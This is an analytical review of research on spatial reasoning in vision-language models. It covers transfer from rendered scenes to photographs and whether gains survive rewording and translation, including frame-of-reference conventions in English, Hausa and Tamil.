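Training on photographs worked better than training on shapes for LLaVA-NeXT and CLIP, about as well for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, and worse for Molmo. So using plain shapes on black backgrounds did not hurt results for three of the five models. This may be because the question is easy. These models can already recognise a person or a dog in a photograph, and the training only has to teach them how to name its position.

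CLIP is the clearest failure. It gained 88 points on shapes and none on photographs. LLaVA-NeXT's result is unreliable, because its score on photographs had a standard deviation of 17 points across the five runs. It did best on photographs after training on only a tenth of the shapes, so it probably overfitted to the shapes when it trained on more of them.

Rizzoli and colleagues also tested the trained models on synthetic pictures with five extra shapes. CLIP's score fell from 100 to 15 per cent and LLaVA-NeXT's to 58, while the other three scored between 89 and 93. CLIP and LLaVA-NeXT were also the two models whose training carried over least to photographs. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but an inexpensive synthetic test like this might show early, without photographs, that a skill won't transfer.

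Training seems to have largely corrected biases in how the models described position. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT often placed objects from the middle of the picture at the top. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL tended to answer "top" or "bottom" for objects at the centre left or centre right. Training on shapes helped most in regions where the models had been weakest. The models also partly learned a convention, since people may disagree about where "top left" ends and "center left" begins.

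Some evidence suggests that training changes the models' internal features as well as their answers. Rizzoli and colleagues trained probes to predict an object's position from those features. After the models were trained on shapes, the probes did better on photographs for LLaVA-OneVision, Molmo and Qwen2-VL, and slightly worse for LLaVA-NeXT. However, the features came from the end of the question, so they may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give.

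### Why did 161,000 photograph questions make models worse?

Rizzoli and colleagues also trained the models on the full COCO set of 161,086 questions. Four of the five then did worse on photographs than before any training:

| | Correct before (per cent) | Correct after the full COCO set | Invalid answers after the full COCO set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Molmo | 37 | 6 | 46 |
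| Qwen2-VL | 39 | 20 | 20 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45 | 26 | 0.3 |
| CLIP | 22 | 36 | 0 |

An earlier version of the paper suggested that large collections of photographs introduce noise and bias, which would make 1,296 shapes look more valuable than 161,086 questions about photographs. The later version's count of invalid answers points to a different explanation. LLaVA-NeXT returned nothing, and Molmo often repeated words such as "center" and "right" until it reached the length limit. A model that had only learned that objects in photographs tend to be in the middle would instead answer "center".

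The training procedure therefore probably failed for these two models. Rizzoli and colleagues used the same learning rate for both sets and allowed up to ten passes through the data. Each pass through the full COCO set had 124 times as many examples as a pass through the other set. A lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse.

LLaVA-OneVision does fit the bias explanation. Almost all its answers were valid, but it scored 11 per cent on the shapes, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. CLIP did as well after training on 1,296 questions about photographs as after training on 161,086. The comparison between equal-sized sets of shapes and photographs is a much better guide to the value of synthetic data.

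### From simulated homes to real videos

In 2024, Ray, Duan and colleagues used simulated scenes and action-based training in *SAT* to teach models spatial reasoning about still images. In *SIMS-V*, Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B on 25,000 questions about videos of simulated homes and tested them on the real videos in VSI-Bench.

The training questions covered the distance between two objects, the direction of an object, and the order in which objects first appear. LLaVA-Video's average score rose from 36.0 to 44.4 per cent. The model also gained 7.7 points on the debiased version of the test.

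| | Practised? | Always giving the most frequent answer | LLaVA-Video, before → after | Gain | Gain on debiased version | Gain for LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | yes | 25.2 | 31.9 → 58.3 | +26.4 | +26.1 | +21.1 |
| Distance | yes | 32.0 | 15.2 → 35.2 | +20.0 | +16.1 | +16.4 |
| Direction | yes | 47.9 | 42.4 → 47.3 | +4.9 | +1.3 | +6.7 |
| Room size | no | 33.1 | 24.1 → 38.1 | +14.0 | +15.5 | +6.0 |
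| Nearest object | no | 25.1 | 44.1 → 53.8 | +9.7 | +9.3 | +1.0 |
| Route | no | 28.4 | 33.5 → 35.1 | +1.6 | −0.9 | −2.5 |
| Number of objects | no | 62.1 | 49.7 → 46.5 | −3.2 | −2.9 | −2.2 |
| Object size | no | 29.9 | 46.9 → 41.2 | −5.7 | −2.4 | −2.7 |

LLaVA-Video gained an average of 17 points on the question types it was trained on and 3 points on the others. The trained types account for about three-quarters of the rise in its overall score.

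The largest gain, on order of appearance, is also the most convincing, because the trained model scored far higher than it could have by always giving the same answer. But a model can answer these questions by recognising objects and tracking when they appeared, without working out where any of them are.

The gain on distance is easier to explain without spatial skill. Before training, LLaVA-Video scored well below what it would have by always giving the same answer, and afterward it scored only three points above that baseline. It may have learned what distances are typical indoors, which would also help with room size. On direction, the trained model still scored slightly lower than it would have by giving the most frequent answers. The best sign of a broader spatial skill is the improvement in choosing the nearest object, which the training did not cover, but LLaVA-OneVision gained only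 one point on that type of question.

Brown and colleagues take the gains on the debiased version as confirmation that the models learned visual reasoning rather than statistical shortcuts. That conclusion is reasonable for order of appearance, where the gain hardly changed. For distance, removing predictable questions doesn't show whether a model is measuring distance or just guessing better.

Another of their experiments shows how much the answer format matters. They trained LLaVA-Video on 5,000 questions of a single type, in either multiple-choice or open-ended form:

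| Question type | Format in VSI-Bench | Gain after multiple-choice training | Gain after open-ended training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | Multiple choice | 28.9 | 10.2 |
| Distance | Open-ended | 11.6 | 16.9 |

Training in the wrong format still helped, so the models learned something besides the format. But for order of appearance, it produced only about a third of the gain from training in the right format.

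### Why three question types beat full coverage

Brown and colleagues chose their three question types after comparing them with a broader mix that matched VSI-Bench's range but left out questions about routes. The three types gave a better overall score at every training-set size from 1,000 to 25,000 questions. Training on only 5,000 questions of these types brought LLaVA-Video's score to 42.5 per cent, close to its final score. Brown and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen types can be more effective than full coverage.

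The result may be due more to leaving out counting questions than to the three types chosen. The broader mix included counting questions, and training on counting alone had made the model worse at counting in real videos. A mix of every type except counting might have done just as well as the three.

They also chose the three types partly from results on VSI-Bench, then compared the mixes on the same benchmark, which somewhat favours those types. Independent tests would be better evidence, and they ran the final models on several. On OpenEQA, which asks questions about surroundings as a robot might see them, LLaVA-Video gained 8.6 points but LLaVA-OneVision only 0.1. On MMRealWorld, which includes high-resolution outdoor images, the gains were 4.5 and 1.1 points.

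LLaVA-Video and LLaVA-OneVision have the same visual encoder and language model, so the difference must come from their earlier training. On OpenEQA, LLaVA-Video rose from 34.6 to 43.2 per cent, about what LLaVA-OneVision scored both before and after training on the simulated videos. The simulated videos may therefore have corrected a weakness particular to LLaVA-Video, such as answering open questions poorly, rather than adding a skill that neither model had.

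### From simulated rooms to real tabletops

In FlowBench, Liu and colleagues tested transfer between scenes that have much less in common. They trained three open models on 317,019 questions about imagined movements in simulated rooms, with no real images, and tested them on both halves of the benchmark:

| Per cent correct | Simulated rooms, before → after | Real tabletops, before → after | Gain on tabletops | Share carried over |
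|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.9 → 76.3 | 42.7 → 59.6 | 16.9 | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 → 76.6 | 42.7 → 67.7 | 25.0 | 77% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 51.1 → 76.7 | 45.0 → 64.9 | 19.9 | 78% |

The visual encoders stayed frozen, so the models must have learned to use their existing features better. This agrees with earlier evidence that models often fail to use the spatial information in their features.

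After this training, scores on the rendered rooms are a poor guide to how these models compare with others. All three score at least 16 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the rooms, but GPT-6 Astra still scores more than 20 points higher than the best of them on the tabletops.

Liu and colleagues point out that the two tests differ in visual style, content, the length of the questions and even some question types. They conclude that the models gained a real ability and didn't just adapt to the task. The tests still have a good deal in common, however. Both use multiple choice and mark the objects with coloured dots, and six types of question appear in both. The results by type give a more detailed picture:

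| Real tabletops, before → after | In the training? | Chance | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which three objects are closest | yes | 7 | 8 → 58 | 11 → 62 | 13 → 61 |
| Whether something is near | yes | 50 | 49 → 80 | 56 → 84 | 56 → 84 |
| Left or right | yes | 50 | 52 → 70 | 52 → 88 | 56 → 81 |
| Which object is closest | yes | 27 | 42 → 61 | 41 → 69 | 35 → 73 |
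| Whether something is hidden | yes | 50 | 37 → 32 | 51 → 62 | 48 → 36 |
| How many objects are near | yes | 25 | 38 → 30 | 30 → 28 | 43 → 31 |
| Which object is closer to the camera | no | 50 | 62 → 63 | 50 → 63 | 59 → 61 |

Every model improved a great deal on the first four types. An answer about the three closest objects counts only if all three letters are right, so practice with the format may explain part of the gain there. Practice is a less likely explanation for the gain on left and right, where the model only chooses between two options.

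All three models got worse at counting nearby objects on the tabletops, although their scores on the same task in the simulated rooms had risen by 24 to 33 points. A likely cause is that the correct count was almost always between two and five in the simulated questions but could be one on a tabletop. Judging distance is probably not the main problem, since the same models became much better at determining whether a single object was near.

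On the real questions about hidden objects, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-2 scored 32 and 36 per cent after training, although always giving the same answer would have scored at least 45. The simulated questions ask whether one object hides another, while the real ones ask whether an object is fully visible or partly blocked. A model that applied its training too literally might give the opposite of the right answer.

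Only one question type in the real test was missing from the training: which object is closer to the camera. Two of the models gained less than three points on it. Qwen3.5-9B gained nearly 13, but it started at exactly 50 per cent and ended level with the others. If the training had taught a general grasp of 3D layout, scores on this type should have improved more.

To find out which part of the task had improved, Liu and colleagues also showed Qwen3-VL the scene after the object had moved, so that it no longer had to imagine the movement. Training on simulated rooms raised its score on these real pictures from 55.7 to 73.6 per cent, a gain of 17.9 points, compared with 16.9 when it had to imagine the movement. The model had become better at recognising where things are in a photograph, but having to imagine a movement still lowered its score by about as much as before.

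### What seems to decide how much carries over

The effect of training on simulated scenes varies greatly with the type of question, even when the pictures and the model stay the same. In FlowBench, the same training raised scores on left-and-right questions by 18 to 35 points but lowered scores on counting. In SIMS-V, the model practised questions about both order of appearance and direction, but improved much more on order of appearance. A single figure for transfer from simulation to reality therefore depends heavily on which questions the test contains.

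The form of the training answers can matter as much. Liu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-VL to write out its reasoning, again using simulated rooms. They compared it with the original model, which they had asked to reason step by step:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gain on simulated rooms | Gain on real tabletops | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer directly | 29.5 | 16.9 | 57% |
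| Trained to write out its reasoning | 14.0 | −2.0 | below zero |

Both copies of the model were trained on simulated rooms, so the images' appearance can't explain why only one improved on real images. Other VLMs wrote the reasoning, which may have included details that suited the simulated rooms but not the tabletops.

The evidence for varied backgrounds is weaker. Painted backgrounds seemed to help in FORG3D, but only by a few answers. Rizzoli and colleagues added three or five extra shapes to their training pictures. With five, Molmo's score on photographs rose from 57 to 65 per cent, but Qwen2-VL's fell from 58 to 54 and LLaVA-OneVision's from 65 to 60. LLaVA-NeXT's score rose most with three, from 42 to 54. Cluttered training pictures may mainly help models that handle clutter poorly.

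Pang and Shi say the small number of objects in FORG3D limited what their model learned. That is plausible for questions about which way something faces, because a model has to know what the front of a dog or a bus looks like. It can't be true of every question, since Rizzoli and colleagues used only five shapes, and three of their models carried over more than half of their gain. None of these studies changed only the number of objects, so the effect of object variety is still unknown.

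Researchers can also create spatial training data without rendering scenes. In *SpaRE*, Ogezi and Shi (2025) generated 3.4 million question-answer pairs from detailed written descriptions of images. They found that a few spatial relations dominate common training sets and most others are rare. Their models improved by up to 49 per cent on What's Up, a benchmark of real photographs. Some of the benefit of rendered training sets may likewise come from practice with uncommon words and relations, which photographs could also provide. Rendered scenes have the advantage of exact answers, whereas a written description may leave out which way an object faces or whose left is meant.

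## Do the results hold in other wordings and other languages?

Nearly all the scores and training gains so far come from English questions, most of them written from templates. Someone asking about the same scene might phrase the question differently, leave the viewpoint unstated, or speak a language in which the correct answer is different.

Kargin and colleagues' probe results can't show how much wording or language matters, because the probes classify an encoder's features, with no text as input or output.

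### Template questions and human ones

CLEVR provides the oldest comparison on rendered scenes. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) paid online workers to write questions about CLEVR's images that a smart robot would struggle to answer. It kept the roughly 32,000 questions that at least two of three other workers answered correctly.

Their own model turns a question into a short program, such as "find the cubes, then count them", and runs it on the image. It was nearly perfect on CLEVR's template questions but scored 54 per cent on questions written by people. The researchers then used human-written questions to train the part that writes the program, without changing the part that handles the image. The score rose to 67 per cent, so about 13 points of the loss came from language rather than vision.

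Wording explains only part of the remaining loss. The workers were trying to write hard questions, and some of these need skills that CLEVR never tests, such as finding the one object with a unique shape. The workers also used "left" and "right" differently from CLEVR's geometric definitions, so a model could follow those definitions exactly and still be marked wrong.

*Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) separates the two causes a little further. Models trained on CLEVR score up to 99.7 per cent on its template questions, but one of them, MDETR, scored 60 per cent on the human-written ones. Kim and colleagues then used the language model GPT-4 as an intermediary. GPT-4 had no access to the image, but it could send MDETR up to 20 template questions, such as whether there was a large cyan ball, and work out an answer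 from the replies. Accuracy rose to 74 per cent with no further training. MDETR could evidently extract enough from the images to settle many of the questions it failed when people's wording was used directly, although GPT-4 also contributed some reasoning.

A cleaner test is to reword the question while keeping the image and the answer the same. Qi and Wang (2026) did this with photographs in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 12,000 pairs of template questions, a fifth of them spatial. Each pair consists of two opposite questions about one photograph, such as "Is the car above the skateboard?" and "Is the car below the skateboard?", and counts as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly.

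| Spatial pairs correct (per cent) | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 66.7 | 96.8 | 30.1 |
| Reworded questions | 62.0 | 87.3 | 25.3 |

Most of the gain from training remained when the questions were reworded. Rewording lowered the trained model's score by nearly ten points and the untrained model's by only five, so training had made the model more sensitive to phrasing. The trained model's score fell more, from 93 to 77 per cent, on a separate set of questions chosen because the original model had failed them. The gain came mainly from "above" and "below", since the model already answered 92 per cent of left-right pairs correctly before training.

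*Geo3DVQA* (2025), a benchmark of aerial images, reports a similar figure. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, a fine-tuned model lost about nine points but still scored well above the model without fine-tuning.

Changing the question format hurt the trained model's performance more than changing the wording did. Qi and Wang also tested the model on What's Up, a set of controlled photographs in which one object is, for example, on or under another. When the model had to choose the right caption from four, it scored 98 per cent, the same as before training. But on yes-or-no questions about the photographs in which one object was under another, training lowered its score from 84.5 to 26.4 per cent, a drop that the caption test did not reveal.

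These images are photographs, so the results concern training on templates in general, not rendering. There seems to be no comparable test on rendered scenes that changes only the wording between training and testing.

Natural wording doesn't always help, either. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how much of the information in a caption's words survives in CLIP's features. With template captions, CLIP kept 81 per cent of the signal for colour but only 18 per cent for spatial relations. When a language model rewrote the captions in more fluent English, the figures were 87 and 15 per cent. The weakness with spatial words appeared in both styles, so the templates hadn't caused it.

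*Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists inflexible language as a drawback of templates and describes a common remedy: having a language model paraphrase them. This adds variety with little effort, but a paraphrase usually keeps the template's viewpoint, while people often change the viewpoint as well as the wording. *OmniSpatial* (2025) favors questions like "If you are entering the classroom, on which side are the students?" over "Is [A] on the right of [B]?" The first sounds more natural, but it also moves the viewpoint from the camera to the doorway, so a model that gets it wrong may have trouble with the phrasing or with perspective-taking.

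*Frame Evidence* (2026) isolates the viewpoint by keeping the images and the two objects fixed and changing only the frame of reference in the question. The right answer changes in some cases but not in others, so a model that ignores the stated frame will still get some questions right. This can be detected only by comparing the model's answers across matched versions of a question.

### Why the right answer depends on the language

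The linguist Stephen Levinson divided frames of reference into three kinds. An absolute frame takes its axes from the compass, an intrinsic frame from the reference object, and a relative frame from a viewer. Languages differ in which of these they use. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use only the absolute frame, so they would say that one ball is south of another rather than in front of it. A scene generator can record which way is north, but a picture of two balls on a bare floor doesn't show it.

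Languages that use the relative frame also differ. A ball has no front, so the speaker has to give it one. Following Levinson, Lee and colleagues list three ways to do this. The arrow *a* points straight ahead from the viewer, and the arrow *r* points to the viewer's right.

Pang and Shi call the *translated* and *reflected* projections translational and reflectional. In the translated projection, which Hausa speakers prefer, the ball's front is *a* and its right is *r*. In the reflected projection, which English speakers prefer, the front is −*a* but the right is still *r*. Tamil speakers prefer the *rotated* projection, which treats the ball like a person who has turned around to face the viewer. Its front is −*a* and its right is −*r*, because the right hand of someone facing you is on your left.

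Now take a picture of a blue ball with a red ball nearer the viewer, and a second picture in which the red ball is off to the viewer's right. The red ball's position relative to the blue one is then:

| Projection | Red ball nearer the viewer | Red ball on the viewer's right |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected (English) | in front | to the right |
| Translated (Hausa) | behind | to the right |
| Rotated (Tamil) | in front | to the left |

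Left-right questions alone would not distinguish English from Hausa, and front-back questions alone would not distinguish English from Tamil, so a test needs both to tell the three languages apart.

The labels in SpaRRTa, which call an object "back" when it is nearer the viewer, happen to fit Hausa better than English.

These conventions are preferences, not strict rules. Hausa speakers can use the English reading of "in front", though they favour it less and may find it confusing. Conventions also spread between languages. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of Indigenous languages who knew more Spanish used the reflected projection, the Spanish convention, more often in their own language.

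### COMFORT: nine models in English

Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, *COMFORT* (Consistent Multilingual Frame of Reference Test), around these differences. One set of its Blender scenes shows two balls, and the other shows a basketball next to an object with a clear front, such as a horse, a bench or a laptop, with a woman looking on. In both sets, one ball moves around the reference object in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 pictures per scene. Varying the colour, size, camera position and other features produces 720 test cases with two balls and 57,600 with objects that have a clear front.

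Every question has the form "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" For the objects that have a front, Lee and colleagues ask it in four ways: with no viewpoint specified, and from the viewpoints of the camera, the woman and the car.

A relation counts as true anywhere within 90 degrees of its exact direction, so a ball at the front left is both "in front" and "to the left". "Yes" is therefore correct for 17 of the 36 positions. A model would score 47 per cent by always answering "yes" and 53 per cent by always answering "no".

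Accuracy depends on which side of 50 per cent a model's probability of "yes" falls, so they also measure how well that probability follows the ball around the circle. If θ is the angle between the ball's position and the exact direction in the question, the ideal value is

λ = (cos θ + 1) / 2,

which is 1 in the exact direction, 0.5 at the sides and 0 on the opposite side. The error is the typical distance from this ideal over *n* test cases:

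ε = √[(1/*n*) Σ(*p*<sub>i</sub> − λ<sub>i</sub>)²],

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the model's probability of "yes", rescaled to run from 0 to 1 because models tend to say "yes" too often. Lee and colleagues multiply it by 100, and random answers score about 46.

Other measures test consistency. For example, the probability that the ball is on the left and the probability that it is on the right should add up to 1, and the last column of the table shows how far they (and the pair for front and back) typically miss. All these results come from questions that name the camera's viewpoint:

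| Model | Accuracy, two balls | Accuracy, fronted objects | Error ε, two balls | Contradiction between opposites, two balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 47 | 47 | 44 | 17 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 47 | 47 | 43 | 21 |
| mBLIP-BLOOMZ | 48 | 52 | 52 | 34 |
| GLaMM | 55 | 47 | 33 | 14 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47 | 55 | 21 | 8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63 | 52 | 26 | 9 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 92 | 86 | 20 | 11 |
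| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 81 | 72 | 22 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 78 | 27 | 14 |
| Random answers | 51 | 51 | 46 | 44 |

(The paper's summary lists three of the accuracies for balls against the wrong models. The figures here are averages of its results for each direction.)

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to every question about the balls, so its accuracy was 47 per cent, yet its error was among the lowest. It was more confident in "yes" when the relation held than when it didn't, so it had picked up the direction but failed to use it in its answers.

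The three BLIP models showed no clear convention, and Lee and colleagues found that these models often misjudged which objects were in the picture. The other six models followed the reflected projection. When the question named no viewpoint, those six also used the camera's viewpoint, as English speakers usually do.

Naming the viewpoint in the question didn't help. Adding "from the camera's viewpoint" lowered InternLM-XComposer2's accuracy from 93 to 86 per cent and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 67 to 52, though it shouldn't change anything for a model that already answers from that viewpoint. GPT-4o scored 53 per cent when the question named the reference object's viewpoint and 49 per cent when it named the woman's, no better than if it had always answered "no".

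Lee and colleagues also conclude that the models are inconsistent, and write that GPT-4o isn't significantly better than random answers on opposites. Their figures don't support this, since GPT-4o's contradiction score is 14 and random answers score 44. The evidence that the models fail to switch viewpoints is much stronger.

### One model in 109 languages

For the multilingual test, Lee and colleagues used only GPT-4o, because the open models were weak in other languages or had done badly in English. They translated the questions with Google Translate and did not state a viewpoint. They kept only the pictures with the ball exactly in front, behind, left or right.

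With four positions, the error needs a different yardstick. Even a model that followed the reflected projection perfectly and with complete confidence would have an error of 35, because the ideal value at the sides is 0.5 and a confident model answers 0 or 1. Measured against either of the other projections, the same model would have an error of 57. The table sets this calculated case beside the published results, with the convention that human speakers prefer in the last column:

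| | Error, reflected | Error, rotated | Error, translated | Speakers prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reflected answers | 35 | 57 | 57 | |
| GPT-4o in English | 36 | 57 | 54 | reflected |
| GPT-4o in Tamil | 40 | 55 | 51 | rotated |
| GPT-4o in Hausa | 41 | 56 | 53 | translated |

In English, GPT-4o behaved almost exactly like the perfect case. In Tamil and Hausa the pattern was slightly less clear, but the model still followed the English convention rather than the local one. The result was the same in nearly all the other languages, and in Turkish and Igbo the fit (34 in both) was at least as close as in English. In a few languages, including Amharic and Konkani, the results were near random.

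Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that English conventions dominate in multilingual VLMs. They suspect the cause is the training data, much of which is captions machine-translated from English.

The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it covers far fewer than the 109 languages tested. Lee and colleagues give a human convention for only three languages, and they take it from earlier linguistic research, not from speakers' descriptions of these pictures. For the other 106, the test shows which convention GPT-4o follows but not whether it is wrong for that language. Many of those languages may well use the reflected projection, as Spanish does. The evidence that English overrides a local convention therefore comes only from Tamil and Hausa.

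Even there, the pictures aren't ideal. Lee and colleagues introduce the three projections as conventions for objects without a front, such as balls, but the multilingual test follows the set-up with horses, cars and sofas, which have fronts. A Hausa speaker looking at a car might use the car's own front instead of projecting one. The set-up with two balls would be a fairer test of the linguistic claim.

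The translations might also encourage an English reading if their phrasing is stilted and modelled on English. Lee and colleagues started with 132 languages and removed 23, either because GPT-4o didn't answer "yes" or "no" as instructed or because the question lost its meaning when translated into the language and back into English. Back-translation can expose garbled sentences, but not phrasing that is correct but stilted. They say that human annotation would be a valuable next step.

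GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test with newer models. Pang and Shi suggest using images from their toolkit, FORG3D, to check whether Lee and colleagues' results generalise. This wouldn't be difficult, because FORG3D already saves a translational and a reflectional caption for every scene and would need only one more, for the rotated projection.

### "This" and "that"

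Words such as "this", "that" and "here" are *deictic*, meaning that what they refer to depends on the situation. Languages differ in how these words divide up space. English and Chinese have two such words for pointing at an object, one for near and one for far. Japanese has three: *kono* (near), *sono* (in between, or near the listener) and *ano* (far). Korean also has three, but Korean speakers use the word for "far" at middle distances, where Japanese speakers tend to say *sono*.

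*Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models* (Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested four open VLMs on these four languages. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Watanabe and colleagues had data from human speakers doing nearly the same task. The data came from Coventry and colleagues (2023), who tested 874 speakers of 29 languages in what they presented as a memory experiment. Participants sat at a long table and named shapes on disks at different distances, as in "that black cross", while the experimenters noted which demonstrative they used, such as "this" or "that".

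Watanabe and colleagues rebuilt the table in Blender and made 60 images, with five shapes in four colours at 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75 metres. They compared how often a model and the human speakers used each word by means of the *Jensen–Shannon distance*. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of proportions and *M* is their average, the distance is

√[(*D*(*P*‖*M*) + *D*(*Q*‖*M*)) / 2],

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The result is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

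| Average distance from human usage | Japanese | Korean | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.50 | too few answers |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Using every word equally often | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

A model beat random word choice at matching human usage in only two of the 15 cases: Qwen3-VL-8B in English and Qwen3-VL-32B in Chinese. The models mostly failed to change words with distance. Japanese speakers' most frequent choice went from *kono* to *sono* to *ano* as the disk moved away. Qwen3-VL-32B chose *kono* most often at every distance, and the other three models chose *sono*.

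The models were often far from human usage in English too, so this isn't simply a case of English conventions taking over. It is also unclear how much of the failure is spatial, because Watanabe and colleagues counted only answers that followed the format and named the colour and shape correctly, and many didn't. Gemma 3 4B met those conditions for 12 of the 60 images in Japanese, and the best result in any language was 50. Models that recognised more images tended to be closer to human usage (a correlation of −0.40), but with 15 cases the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.76 to 0.14.

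The images also show a disk on a table with no listener, which matters in Japanese because *sono* can mean "near you". Coventry and colleagues, by contrast, varied the listener's position.

Watanabe and colleagues used a single prompt, which they wrote in English and translated with Gemini. The English version told the model to choose between "this" and "that", so the Japanese and Korean translations offered only two words. The researchers added the third word by hand. Without it, the models couldn't have given the answer that Japanese speakers prefer at 1.5 metres, and this would have been wrongly counted as the models' mistake.

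### Translated photographs, exam questions and tests without pictures

Other multilingual evidence comes from photographs. In *Blind to Position, Biased in Language*, An, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared ten languages using English *referring expressions* and their translations. A referring expression is a short description that picks out one thing in a photograph, such as "the zebra on the left". In one test, the multilingual encoder SigLIP2 had to find the photograph that an expression described. On the RefCOCO collection, it ranked the right photograph first for 61 per cent of the expressions in English, 45 to 54 per cent in eight of the other languages, and only 14 per cent in German.

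German is a widely used language, so the problem probably lies in the translated text or in how the encoder handles it, not in how German speakers describe space. Averaging the encoder's internal features over translations of the same expression raised the German score to 26 per cent and the English one slightly, to 63. This suggests that much of the loss comes from language processing in general. By the researchers' count, only 23 to 62 per cent of the expressions mention position, depending on the collection.

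The benchmark also keeps the English expression's target in the other languages. If a language's speakers would use their word for "left" for a different object, the benchmark would mark the correct choice as wrong. This may not matter much for these ten languages, which include neither Tamil nor Hausa, but it prevents the benchmark from detecting the kind of difference that COMFORT tests for.

*PISA-Bench* (2025) presents questions from the international PISA school tests, with their images, in six languages. Models did substantially worse outside English and made many errors on spatial and geometric questions. These are separate findings, so they don't show that changing the language hurts performance more on spatial questions than on others. Watanabe and colleagues mention MMBench, a broader test on which most models also did worse in Chinese than in English, though the gap may be smaller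 for models that do well in English. They found few other benchmarks that test spatial reasoning in more than one language.

To find out whether part of the loss arises before any picture is involved, researchers can remove the pictures. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, gave language models written spatial problems in English, Chinese and Arabic. They built the problems separately in each language instead of translating them, while keeping the underlying computation the same. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 problems of each type:

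| Per cent correct | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining relations (A is left of B, B is above C) | 49 | 48 | 31 |
| Tracking turns and changes of viewpoint | 28 | 28 | 26 |
| Following a series of moves | 62 | 53 | 58 |

The 18-point gap between English and Arabic on combining relations is too large to be due to chance. The smaller differences in the bottom row could be due to chance, since the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about five points. The pattern also varies with the version of the model. Before instruction training, Qwen scored 50 per cent on combining relations in English and 40 per cent in both Chinese and Arabic. After instruction training, the gap with English closed for Chinese but not for Arabic.

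When the task was to combine relations, probes recovered slightly more information from Qwen's internal features in Arabic than in Chinese, although its Arabic answers were much worse. The other model, Llama-3-8B, gave almost no correct answers in any language, but probes recovered about as much information from its features as from Qwen's.

A VLM contains a language model, so a weakness like the one in Arabic could well carry over to questions about pictures. But the models tested are small and older. The problems also state every relation in words, so they can't show whether a model matches the Arabic word for "left" to the correct side of an image, or which side of a ball it treats as the front.

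### Would training in English help in Hausa?

No published study appears to have tested whether training on rendered scenes with English questions improves a model's answers in another language. Pang and Shi, for example, used English templates for their training questions.

Some of the skill ought to carry over, because working out where things are doesn't depend on the language of the question. But the English convention for naming directions might carry over too. Suppose a model learns the English labels for two-ball scenes perfectly and applies them to questions in other languages. By the preferred Hausa convention, it would answer every left-right question correctly and every front-back question incorrectly. In Tamil it would be the other way round. If both kinds of question were equally common, the model would score 50 per cent in each language, which would look like guessing. Researchers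 would have to report left-right and front-back scores separately to see the pattern.

Rendered scenes are well suited to such a test. The same image can accompany a question in any language, so a difference between the answers can't come from the picture. Photographs share this advantage, but a scene generator also records every object's position. So once researchers know the convention, they can change the rule that turns an angle into a word and relabel 100,000 images automatically.

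They are just as easy to relabel wrongly. If someone translates "The red ball is in front of the blue ball" into Hausa and keeps the answer, the positions are still exact and the sentence may be grammatical, but every front-back label contradicts what most speakers would say. Back-translation wouldn't reveal the mistake. A model that had learned natural Hausa would score worse than one that treated Hausa as English with different words. Training on these labels would teach a model the same mistake.

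To avoid this, researchers need native speakers, but only a handful of layouts to tell the three projections apart. It is better to have speakers describe the scenes in their own words than to ask whether a caption is acceptable, because a Hausa speaker might accept the English reading but not describe the scene that way. Where speakers disagree, researchers can compare a model's answers with the spread of human answers, as Watanabe and colleagues did, instead of marking one answer correct.
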